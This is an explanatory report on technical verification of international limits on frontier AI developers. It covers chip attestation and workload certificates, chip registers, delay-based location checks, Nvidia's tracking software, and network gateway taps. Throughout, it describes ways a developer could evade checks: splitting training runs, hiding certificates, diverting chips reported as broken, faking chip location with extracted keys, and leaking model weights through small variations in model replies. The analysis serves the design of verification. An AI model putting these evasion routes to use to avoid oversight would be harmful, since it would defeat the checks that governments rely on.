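# Applying international verification tools to frontier AI developers: technical requirements and obstacles

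## What would an international verifier need to establish about an AI developer?

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to it. Applied to artificial intelligence, it would mean that a state, an international body or an appointed inspectorate (the verifier) checks whether the companies that train and serve the most capable AI models (the developers) follow rules that governments have agreed on. A rule might cap the computation that goes into a model, or forbid a company from offering a model until it has been tested for dangerous abilities. The most capable models, usually called frontier models, need many thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings and draw a great deal of power. Proposals for AI verification mostly start with these buildings because they are much harder to hide than software, which is also easy to copy.

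### Why states might want checks

A government that limits its own AI industry takes a risk if it cannot see whether its rivals do the same. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) begin with dangers that cross borders, such as AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build or that escapes human control. A state that acts alone weakens its own industry and may do little to reduce these dangers, because another state's models can also cause them. The researchers therefore expect that rivals might accept limits only if each can check the other. They write that lawmakers in both the United States and China already appear to have backed away from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind.

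Verification might also replace broad export restrictions. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to whole countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If a verifier could establish what exported chips were being used for, the United States could pursue the same security aims while letting sellers keep more of their revenue.

Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could leak trade secrets, slow innovation and concentrate information and power in whoever runs it. A successful check also does not show that the rule was worth having, since a verifier may prove that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train even though the model is dangerous. Their paper leaves the choice of rules to others. It rests on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and has not been through formal peer review. Because it is a design study, its claims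 about what could work are mostly about devices that nobody has yet built or attacked.

### Talks between the United States and China

No agreement that both limits frontier AI and provides for checks on developers appears to have been in force at the end of November 2026. The nearest thing is a set of talks between the two leading AI powers. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in May, and by 24 September, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, their governments had held a first dialogue on it. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week they put the arrangement on a regular footing. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which agree on the substance: a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round in November,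 and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. (The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", its preferred name for AI.)

The November meetings produced promises but little written text. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody gave details of their content or timing. Bessent also said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that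 no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Even the incident channel would need arrangements that do not yet exist. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other government on which reports to share, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought that the modest September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. The channel also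 depends on both sides reporting truthfully. Verification is a much larger undertaking because it has to work even when one side does not.

Politics can change quickly, though. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which states cooperated faster and more deeply than most people would have expected. If a comparable AI crisis occurred, governments would have to use whatever verification tools were ready.

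### Chips, models and data centres

An accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic used in AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's TPUs are another. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input to produce an output.

Training sets the model's weights. The accelerators run the model on a batch of examples, measure how far its outputs fall short of the target, calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and adjust all the weights slightly. They repeat this an enormous number of times, and because thousands of chips share the work, they must keep exchanging results. During inference, when someone uses the finished model, the weights stay fixed and the chips only compute outputs. The same accelerators can usually do both jobs, and a visitor cannot tell which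 one is under way by looking at a rack.

Weights are the developer's most closely guarded property because they are expensive to produce but small enough to carry away. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A verifier that demanded a copy would create a serious risk of theft, and most of the technical difficulty in AI verification comes from learning about a model without taking a copy of its weights.

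The basic tool for this is the hash, a short fingerprint that a public procedure computes from a file. SHA-256, a common procedure, yields 256 bits whether the file holds one sentence or a whole model. If a single weight changes, the hash comes out completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a model from its hash or to make a second file that matches. A developer that hands over the hash of its weights in January has made a commitment to that file. In June, inspectors can compute the hash of the weights again inside a trusted cluster, a small computing facility that both sides have secured, and compare the two. A match proves that nobody has swapped the file since January, but not that the developer handed over the right hash to begin with.

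In a typical large AI data centre, each server holds several accelerators, and the servers are stacked in racks. Very fast short links join the chips within a server or rack. A second network of switches and optical cables connects the racks into one cluster, so a single training run can use thousands of chips. Other connections lead to storage and to the outside world, including users sending requests. Management software decides which job runs on which chips and records this. Power lines and cooling pipes serve every rack. A verifier could in principle collect evidence at any of these points. For example, a chip can sign a statement about itself and its software (attestation), a network tap can copy the traffic on a cable, and a meter can measure the power supplied.

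### The four tasks

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job between declared and undeclared computing. Computing is declared if the developer has reported it, preferably in a form that keeps the contents confidential, and undeclared otherwise.

The verifier has to confirm that declared work ran as claimed. A developer might submit the code and data of a harmless training run when the model came from a different one, or might say that one model answered users' requests when another did. The verifier must also confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rule requires, such as a passing score on a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. Both checks are needed because a developer could report a run accurately even though the resulting model fails the test, or could submit a different model for testing.

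To detect undeclared work, the verifier must account for all chip time at the data centres it knows about. It must also look for data centres it does not know about, and for large collections of chips that are spread across many small sites but run as one system.

These claims are meant to cover every case, so if all of them hold, the developer has not used large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months, to break the rule. Baker and colleagues chose that threshold partly to spare small companies and private users, and partly because methods based on sampling and estimates struggle to tell a small violation from noise. The threshold leaves a gap because, as they concede, a frontier model may be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

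A developer that knows the system will cheat where the verifier is least likely to detect it. If the verifier's four tasks had hypothetical detection rates of 90, 90, 90 and 30 per cent, the system would catch that developer 30 per cent of the time, and raising one of the 90s to 99 would not change that. Baker and colleagues note an exception, in which a developer might split a violation between stolen computing time in known data centres and in hidden ones, so that no single task reveals much.

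### Six layers of evidence

They propose to remedy this by covering each task in several ways. They describe six "layers", each a family of methods that would address all four tasks if fully developed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Chips record and sign traces of what they run | Unsolved technical problems; untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
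| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | Hard to build and secure; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total chip use; secure chips rerun samples of declared work | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected, non-public channel | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
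| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather human, cyber and signals intelligence | Adversarial; hard for third parties to confirm |

Redundancy helps a great deal if the layers fail independently. Two layers that each catch a violation half the time will together catch it three times in four. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which seems fair for a chip feature and a whistleblower. The claim is weaker for network taps and analogue sensors, because both would probably send their evidence to trusted clusters for analysis. A cheat who corrupted those clusters could defeat both layers.

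The layers also differ in readiness. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and espionage have long been used and need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would expose a violation that a government was helping to hide. Some security features of the kind the chip layer needs are already common because they are used for ordinary cybersecurity. However, Baker and colleagues expect verification through the chip, tap and sensor layers to remain open to circumvention until there has been substantial further research.

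### Three rules and one invented developer

What a verifier must do depends on the rule it is checking. The example here is a hypothetical developer with 100,000 accelerators in three data centres. It owns the 50,000 in the largest data centre, and rents 30,000 from a cloud company in the same country and 20,000 from another cloud company abroad. In this example, each accelerator sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training.

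The first example is a cap on training compute of 10²⁶ operations per model, which involves all four tasks. The developer's whole fleet of chips could reach the cap in about 29 days, and the 20,000 chips rented abroad could reach it alone in about 145. The verifier must confirm that the declared run happened as described, including the weights it started from, since otherwise the developer could split training into two consecutive runs that each stay below the cap. The property check is then mostly arithmetic, because the model's size and design and the amount of training data determine the number of operations. Ruling out undeclared training takes more work, because the verifier must account for all three known data centres and search for others.

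How precise the verifier must be depends on how close the developer's declared training is to the cap. A wholly secret run that reached the cap of 10²⁶ operations would use about 8 per cent of the fleet's time over a year. If the developer has openly trained a model to nine-tenths of the cap, another 10²⁵ operations would bring it to the limit, and any more would be a violation. Those 10²⁵ operations would use about 0.8 per cent of the fleet's time over a year, equivalent to 800 accelerators running for the year, which is close to the lower edge of what Baker and colleagues count as large-scale.

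If a rule allows the developer to serve only tested models, verification focuses more on declared work. The verifier needs to establish that the tests took place, what they found, and that the model answering users is the one that passed. A commitment to the weights ties the tested file to a declared one, but the verifier needs further evidence that the chips were actually running that file. Sending questions to the public product is simpler, but Baker and colleagues list its limits: a developer may recognise the tester and answer with a different model, outside questions reveal little about how a model was trained, and they miss non-public uses, such as a large disinformation operation. To rule out large-scale non-public use, the verifier again has to account for known data centres and look for hidden ones, though this search would probably miss an untested model running on a handful of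 servers.

The narrowest of the three rules forbids training on chips that the developer has reserved for inference. Suppose these are the 30,000 accelerators rented domestically. The verifier has to confirm that the declared workloads ran on them, that those workloads were inference, with the weights staying fixed, and that all chip time in the reserved pool is accounted for. It also has to check that the chips have not been swapped. It need not search for hidden data centres to enforce the rule as written, because the rule covers only particular chips at a known address. A government that adopted the rule to slow the training of new models would still need that search, because the developer could train them in a secret data centre without breaking the rule.

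A rule that limits reserved chips to inference also needs careful wording. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a model produces large numbers of answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the developer uses the grades to adjust the model's weights. Producing the answers is technically inference. If the reserved chips produce the answers and the developer's own data centre updates the weights, the reserved chips have run only inference but have still contributed to training a new model. The negotiators would have to decide whether that counts as a violation before inspectors could look for it.

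## What must AI chips prove about themselves, and how is each one accounted for?

The most direct evidence about a computation would come from the chip that performed it. If each of the 30,000 accelerators the example developer reserved for inference kept a trustworthy record of its work, the verifier could read the records instead of reconstructing the work from power use or network traffic. Baker and colleagues see this as the main advantage of building verification into the chip, since every other technical method observes the accelerator from outside and has to allow for error. But the records are useful only if nobody can forge them and the verifier knows about every chip that should be producing them.

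### From power-on to a signed record

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are large numbers. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. An accelerator suited to verification holds a private key in circuitry that should stop the chip's owner from reading or replacing the key. The manufacturer certifies which public key belongs to which chip.

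Secure boot controls which software a chip starts with. When the power comes on, the chip runs a short program built into its circuits at the factory. This program checks the signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if an approved party has signed it. That software checks the next piece in the same way, and so on up to the system software, which manages the chip while it is on. The approved party is normally the manufacturer, though Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer that authority to a verifier. System software can record which programs run, so a developer that could replace it could also falsify the records. At a minimum, secure boot has to be tamper-evident, meaning that inspectors who examine a random sample of chips would notice if someone had disabled it.

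Attestation lets the verifier check a chip's software remotely. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded, signs the hash together with the random number, and sends the result back. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's public key and compares the hash with that of the approved software. Because the random number is new each time, the developer cannot replay an answer the chip gave before someone changed its software.

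Confidential computing lets two parties run a program on their combined data without revealing that data to each other. Suppose the verifier has secret test questions about biological weapons, and the developer has a secret model. Both inspect a program that puts the questions to the model and outputs only "pass" or "fail". Each then encrypts its data and releases the decryption key only to a chip that has attested that it is running this program. The chip decrypts the data in protected memory, runs the test and signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations on existing confidential computing hardware with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

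A workload certificate ties one job to one chip. The system software hashes the job's weights, code, data and outputs, and the chip signs the list of hashes. In the pool reserved for inference, the hash of the weights should be the same before and after every job. Under a training cap, the certificates would expose a run that the developer had split in two, because the hash of the weights at the end of the first part would reappear at the start of the second.

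Baker and colleagues point to an open-source tool that already produces a limited kind of workload certificate. Getting a complete set of certificates is harder, because a developer could hand over those for harmless jobs and delete the rest. They propose keeping secure boot permanently on, with system software that records every job. A counter that only goes up would help expose deletions, since a verifier that received certificates 400 and 402 would know to ask for 401. A developer could also scramble the weights before loading them so that their hash matches nothing on file. Baker and colleagues list recognizing disguised models and data among the problems that still need research.

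### What current chips have

According to Baker and colleagues, Nvidia, Google and Huawei have each implemented a version of confidential computing, which includes secure boot, or announced plans for one in recent years. They do not list Amazon, which designs its own Trainium accelerators, but Trainium may still have such features.

The public evidence is most detailed for Nvidia. Its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, works with three generations of data-centre GPU (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin), but Converge Digest reports that it supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper chips can still do some of what attestation requires. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration of a location check on H100s, which are Hopper chips, that relies on the chip signing to prove its identity.

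These features were designed for customers who want to protect their own data, and a customer may be free to leave them off. For verification, they must always be on and must withstand attacks by the chip's owner, who may have a government's help.

### Why a rival might reject the signature

A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would rely on signatures from chips that an American company designed. If the company kept copies of the private keys, or an intelligence agency obtained them, someone could sign false certificates that passed every check. A designer or supplier could also add a hidden circuit that switches off the record-keeping on a secret command. An American inspector would have the same worries about Huawei's chips.

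A chip's owner may also distrust it if a rival country made it. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors into Chinese systems, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia denies that they could.

Even an honest manufacturer makes mistakes, and the record of hardware security is poor. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who in 2020 used a laptop to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and related functions. There has been some progress. The iPhone's secure boot, which hobbyists once broke routinely, now resists publicly known attacks on phones with up-to-date software. But security experts told the researchers that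 chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Several also recommended a separate region of the chip devoted only to security, which Nvidia's GPUs lack.

A manufacturer can correct some flaws with a software update, but not a flaw in the circuits or in a first boot program stored in read-only memory. If someone finds such a flaw after a treaty has come into force, the parties must accept it or spend years replacing what may be millions of accelerators. Baker and colleagues conclude that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust enough, but might turn out to be adequate. Some other verification designs do the checking with separate equipment, so they don't need a chip that all parties trust.

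### Comparing a finished chip with its design

To rule out a hidden circuit, the verifier would have to know what the designer intended and what the factory made. Engineers write a chip's logic in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language. Software turns this code into a layout of billions of transistors and their wiring, which the factory builds in layers. A verifier would need to photograph the finished layers, reconstruct the circuit, and show that it does what the code specifies and nothing else.

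Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an open research problem. It would also require Nvidia or Huawei to disclose its most valuable designs to inspectors whom a rival state trusts. For the much simpler monitoring devices that might sit beside AI chips, they suggest scanning the devices and taking apart a random sample. Sampling the AI chips themselves could miss tampering if only a few were altered. If 1 per cent of the developer's 100,000 chips had been altered, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With only 100 altered chips, the chance would fall to about 26 per cent.

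Inspectors could also look for tampering at the factory, since an attacker might alter the design files before production or change the chip during manufacture. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys the whole process, finds that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends several overlapping defences. This is consistent with the limits of teardowns, which would not reveal that someone had copied a private key at the factory, because the chip would still match its design.

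### A register of chips

Accounting for chips requires less trust in their circuits. Baker and colleagues propose that companies declare the large clusters they own, which could be organised through a register of individual chips. Inspectors would then check the location and ownership of randomly sampled chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. People who own only a few chips might be exempt.

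For such a check to work, the register would need an entry for each chip when it leaves the factory, giving its serial number, model and, if it can attest, its public key. Later entries would record which server the chip went into, who owns the server and the address where it is running. The register would also need a common unit for comparing different chip models. Baker and colleagues consider this information less sensitive than the details of what the chips compute. An enemy could use the addresses to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

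Transfers are a weak point because a chip can go missing while the seller and buyer each say the other has it. A sensible rule would keep the seller responsible until the buyer confirms that the chip has arrived. Rentals need separate treatment because the register would not show who was using a rented chip. The 20,000 accelerators that the example developer rents abroad would appear only under the foreign cloud company's name.

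A developer could also divert working chips by reporting them as broken, since a large fleet will always have some out of service. If it wrote off 5 per cent of its chips each year and nobody checked, it could move 5,000 working accelerators to a secret site. At the assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, more than half of the 10²⁶ cap. Inspectors would therefore have to see retired chips destroyed, or at least a random sample of them, before removing them from the register.

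### What the treaty draft of November 2025 would track

The most demanding proposal for chip tracking comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the example cap, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

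Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, track new ones as factories produce them, and monitor how they are used. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent in other chips, together outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant features inside the chips, which could later reduce the number of inspections and permit more uses.

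The limit of 16 fits the thresholds, although it looks strict. If each H100 sustains the same 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach 10²². A small group could therefore train a model that should have had approval, but it would struggle to reach the banned range. Someone could still link many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days if the slower connections between sites didn't reduce their speed.

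### Hidden sites

Checks inside known data centres cannot detect forbidden work done elsewhere. A developer might supply flawless certificates from its three declared sites while training a banned model at a fourth, unknown to the verifier. Everything the developer declared would be true, so inspecting the declared sites more closely would not reveal the violation.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification recommends mainly tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. Many data centres do not train AI, and advanced chips come through a supply chain with few suppliers at its critical stages. A verifier can count chips as they leave the factory and look for any that fail to arrive. Tracking chips also works better when training is spread over many small sites, which would not stand out in a satellite image.

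The register is much less useful for tracking chips sold before it existed. To find those, Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records and compulsory reporting with intelligence work, checks on electricity consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Nobody has tested this combination against a government determined to hide a stockpile.

A case from October 2026 shows how little a remote clue may establish. The Israeli security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips, whose export to China the United States restricts, through monitoring software that a more careful operator would not have left open to the internet. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* notes that Lava could not determine the chips' physical location. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*,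 Lava warned that traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere, and that the finding did not prove an export violation.

Nvidia dismissed the finding. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases had shown less than half of one per cent of controlled products being diverted, and that tens of millions of its GPUs are in service in approved countries. Even that small a share could matter to a treaty. Half of one per cent of ten million is 50,000, and that many high-end accelerators in one place would reach the 10²⁶ cap in about two months. This is a deliberately pessimistic case, because many of the GPUs are probably weaker and smugglers supply many different buyers.

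A more ambitious remedy is a chip that stops working, or works very slowly, unless it regularly receives a signed licence. Baker and colleagues explain that a verifier could withhold the licence until it had seen satisfactory workload certificates, so chips at a hidden site would soon become useless. But the verifier could then shut down another country's AI industry, which few governments would accept. In a milder version, the developer's own designated chips would issue the licences and the verifier would only observe. Both versions require chips that resist tampering by their owner, and neither affects older chips without the feature.

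### How signal delay reveals location

A register entry records where a chip is supposed to be, and a location check tests whether it is there. Satellite positioning is unsuitable because attackers can fake its signals and data-centre walls often block them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to reply. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the signed reply arrives one millisecond after the server sends the number, the round trip was at most about 300 kilometres, so the chip is within about 150 kilometres of the server. Each landmark's measurement places the chip inside a circle around that landmark, and measurements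 from several landmarks confine it to the area where the circles overlap.

An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the reply arrive early. If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, a quick reply to the Malaysian landmark is therefore strong evidence that it is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because either smuggling or an indirect network route could explain it. Every unexplained tenth of a millisecond adds 15 kilometres to the possible distance, so precise checks need landmarks close by. AI Frontiers cites earlier research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. It also quotes a former Intel firmware engineer who thinks Nvidia could add the function with a modest software update.

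The guarantee depends on the private key staying in the chip. Someone who extracted it could put a copy in a cheap device next to the Malaysian landmark and ship the accelerator to China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

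A chip in a crate cannot respond to delay measurements. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that these measurements show little while chips are being shipped or stored. It suggests using them as a first check and following up anomalies with video or an inspection. Whoever keeps the register would also have to investigate long silences, or a smuggler could escape notice by keeping the chip offline.

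### Nvidia's requirement of November 2026

Nvidia already uses location checks commercially. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that customers install to monitor their GPUs. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot disable a chip and that smugglers could decline to install it. Nvidia then began requiring enrolment from Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

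On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence software for "non-US Neocloud providers", companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out accelerators. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. Nvidia also said it would continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery.

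Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that no outside party has checked this number. Those GPUs are at most about 1 per cent of the tens of millions that Nvidia says are in service, although that total may include chips that are of little use for frontier AI. Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect, which chips it applies to or what happens to a company that refuses.

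Nvidia's announcement does not give the accuracy of the software's location estimates. Voltgrid News reports a figure of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, citing a Tech Times article that attributes it to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That figure describes delay-based checks in general and was not measured on Fleet Intelligence. Accuracy of that order would usually be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, which is what export control needs. It would not distinguish a declared data centre from a secret one across the same city, so it would be much less useful against a government that hides chips on its own territory.

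A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia without moving them. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the US government moved in November to limit such access. Nvidia says it is applying the new rules worldwide. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification within 180 days, followed by a study of further features such as protection against tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

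All these measures serve one country's export policy. An international verifier could use the same technique, but it would need landmark servers that every party trusted, since whoever controls a landmark could misreport its position or how long a reply took. It would also need to cover chips from Huawei and other makers, and chips inside the United States, which Nvidia's requirement leaves out.

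## What must be attached to a data centre's network?

A register shows where accelerators are but not what they compute, and a rival state may not trust the certificates that the chips sign. A network tap can provide separate evidence by observing the data centre's traffic, regardless of who made the accelerators. Thousands of accelerators must exchange results to train a model together, and most secret computations are of little use to a developer until the results leave the building.

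*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a gateway device for the links between a data centre and the outside world. The device would process every packet (a small block of data sent over a network) that enters or leaves. The design is still conceptual, although most of its parts already exist in other equipment.

### What the gateway records

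Users' requests usually arrive encrypted. Equipment at the data centre's entrance decrypts them and passes them to the servers through the internal network. The gateway would sit directly behind this equipment, where requests and replies are readable. It would hash the contents of the packets in groups and send the verifier only the hashes, while the developer would store the underlying data. The verifier could later pick a hash and require the developer to bring the matching data to a trusted cluster for recomputation.

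Suppose the example developer secretly answers users with an untested model. The hashes commit it to those answers before it knows which ones the verifier will choose. If it substitutes answers from the tested model, they will not match the hashes, and if it presents the real answers, the tested model should fail to reproduce them. The gateway is therefore suited to enforcing the rule that a developer may serve only tested models. Because the gateway covers replies to every user, the developer cannot evade the check by recognising the tester.

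A hash hides its input only if there are too many possible inputs to try. Language models produce text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token and the rest of the hashed data was predictable, the verifier could compute all 200,000 hashes in advance and read every reply. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that within a month one specialised chip could work out any plausible passage shorter than about seven tokens. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing packets in larger groups, such as 100 at a time.

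### How each side watches the other

The verifier has to trust the processor that computes the hashes. But that processor handles requests and replies in readable form, so the developer needs proof that the processor sends out only hashes.

A passive optical splitter provides this proof. It is a piece of glass that divides the light from one fibre between two others, and it contains no processor or software that anyone could corrupt. A splitter on the cable to the verifier gives the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives. The developer knows what data went through the gateway, so it can compute each hash itself and check it against the copy. Optical isolators, which let light travel in only one direction, prevent the developer from using its fibre to interfere with the verifier's.

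Correct hashes could still carry a message if the processor varied when it sent them. To prevent this, the hashes pass through another device, controlled by the developer, which forwards them at regular intervals. The verifier can use a splitter on that device's output to confirm that the hashes are unchanged.

Each processor in the gateway has to be trusted by only one side, so nobody has to prove to both sides that a chip is free of hidden circuits.

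### Random numbers that neither side controls

The developer might try to send out the results of secret work inside ordinary traffic. It could hide information in each packet's header, which works like the address on an envelope and has some parts the sender can choose, or in the spacing between packets. To prevent this, the gateway would overwrite the parts of the header that the sender can choose and release packets on a fixed schedule.

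The gateway could set some of these parts to zero, but others must stay unpredictable because an outsider who guessed them might hijack the connection. It therefore needs random numbers for those parts. If a single party supplied the numbers, that party could hide a message in them.

The solution is for the developer and the verifier to generate the random numbers jointly. Each side's device picks a number and hands over a commitment to it. Once both have committed, the devices reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the two bits agree and 1 where they differ. If the developer picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's number, and the result is random as long as at least one of them chose randomly. The devices would prepare these numbers in bulk and use them in a fixed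 order, so packets would not have to wait. Both sides could use splitters to check that the gateway had used the right number each time.

### Size and speed

Cankaya and colleagues require the gateway to cover every outside link, fit existing sites with about 100,000 accelerators or more, and add as little delay as possible. It must also handle millions of packets a second, the minimum for a single 100-gigabit link of the kind common at the edge of a data centre.

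Their estimate of the load is deliberately high. They assume that 100,000 accelerators produce 200 million tokens a second and that each token travels separately in about 200 bytes of formatting. That comes to 40 gigabytes a second, or 320 gigabits, which would fill three 100-gigabit links and part of a fourth. Putting several tokens in each packet would reduce the load considerably.

The evidence that the equipment can keep up with network traffic comes from its individual parts. Germany's stock exchange uses dozens of programmable network taps to timestamp trades, and other researchers have built devices that rewrite packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. The researchers' own simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of the capacity of a single link. The researchers expect a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and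 they want security specialists to attack the design.

### What the gateway leaves unproved

The design depends on every signal that leaves the building going through the gateway. A hidden radio link or a signal sent along the power supply would bypass the gateway. The verifier must therefore also physically monitor a building that the developer controls, and Cankaya and colleagues treat this monitoring as a separate problem.

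Even with the building sealed, information can leak through the model's replies, the largest remaining channel. Small variations in how chips do arithmetic can change which token a model picks, so recomputation has to tolerate some differences. A dishonest developer could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. In a fully used cluster of 200,000 accelerators, that would total about 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. On the same assumptions, the example developer's largest site, with 50,000 accelerators, could leak a two-terabyte model in about 19 days. These figures are for the worst case, in which the developer manipulates every reply, but they show that the gateway's value depends heavily on making inference repeatable.

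The gateway also does not prevent secret computation inside the site. A developer could train a forbidden model there and send out only a short result, such as the answer to a research question. The design does not limit hidden incoming messages, so instructions for the secret work could arrive disguised as user requests. To rule out such work, the verifier would need evidence of how the developer used the accelerators' time. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) combines taps with recomputation for this purpose.

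### Taps between accelerators

Training requires exchanges that need not cross the gateway, but taps inside the data centre could observe them. Internal taps are therefore better suited to a training cap. They could also help enforce the rule against training on the 30,000 reserved accelerators, since inference does not require these exchanges.

Baker and colleagues consider placing taps at two levels. Taps on individual accelerators would capture the most data, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware, because the links there carry terabytes a second, Nvidia's link technology is proprietary, and the memory sits in the same package as the chip. Links between servers or racks are slower, more standardised and easier to modify, but taps there would miss data exchanged between chips within the same server or rack.

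Even the slower internal links carry about 100 gigabytes a second each, so a tap on one of them could have to handle more than twice the traffic that Cankaya and colleagues estimate for all the outside links of a site with 100,000 accelerators. The tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to record a random sample or analyse the data as it passes. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that optical taps inside a data centre would cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the centre's total upfront cost, compared with under 0.01 per cent for taps on the outside links.

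Interpreting the recordings is harder than making them. A tap would capture fragments of data and kernels, the small programs that run on accelerators. The verifier would have to show that these fragments came only from the declared work. It could predict from the declared code what traffic should appear, or work backwards from the traffic to the code. Baker and colleagues describe both approaches and call the problem unsolved.

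The taps might also put the developer at risk, because a hidden function in them could copy its data or sabotage its network. Baker and colleagues suggest vetting the devices and also keeping them off the internet, so that the verifier could not easily send a command to many of them at once.

### A processor beside each accelerator

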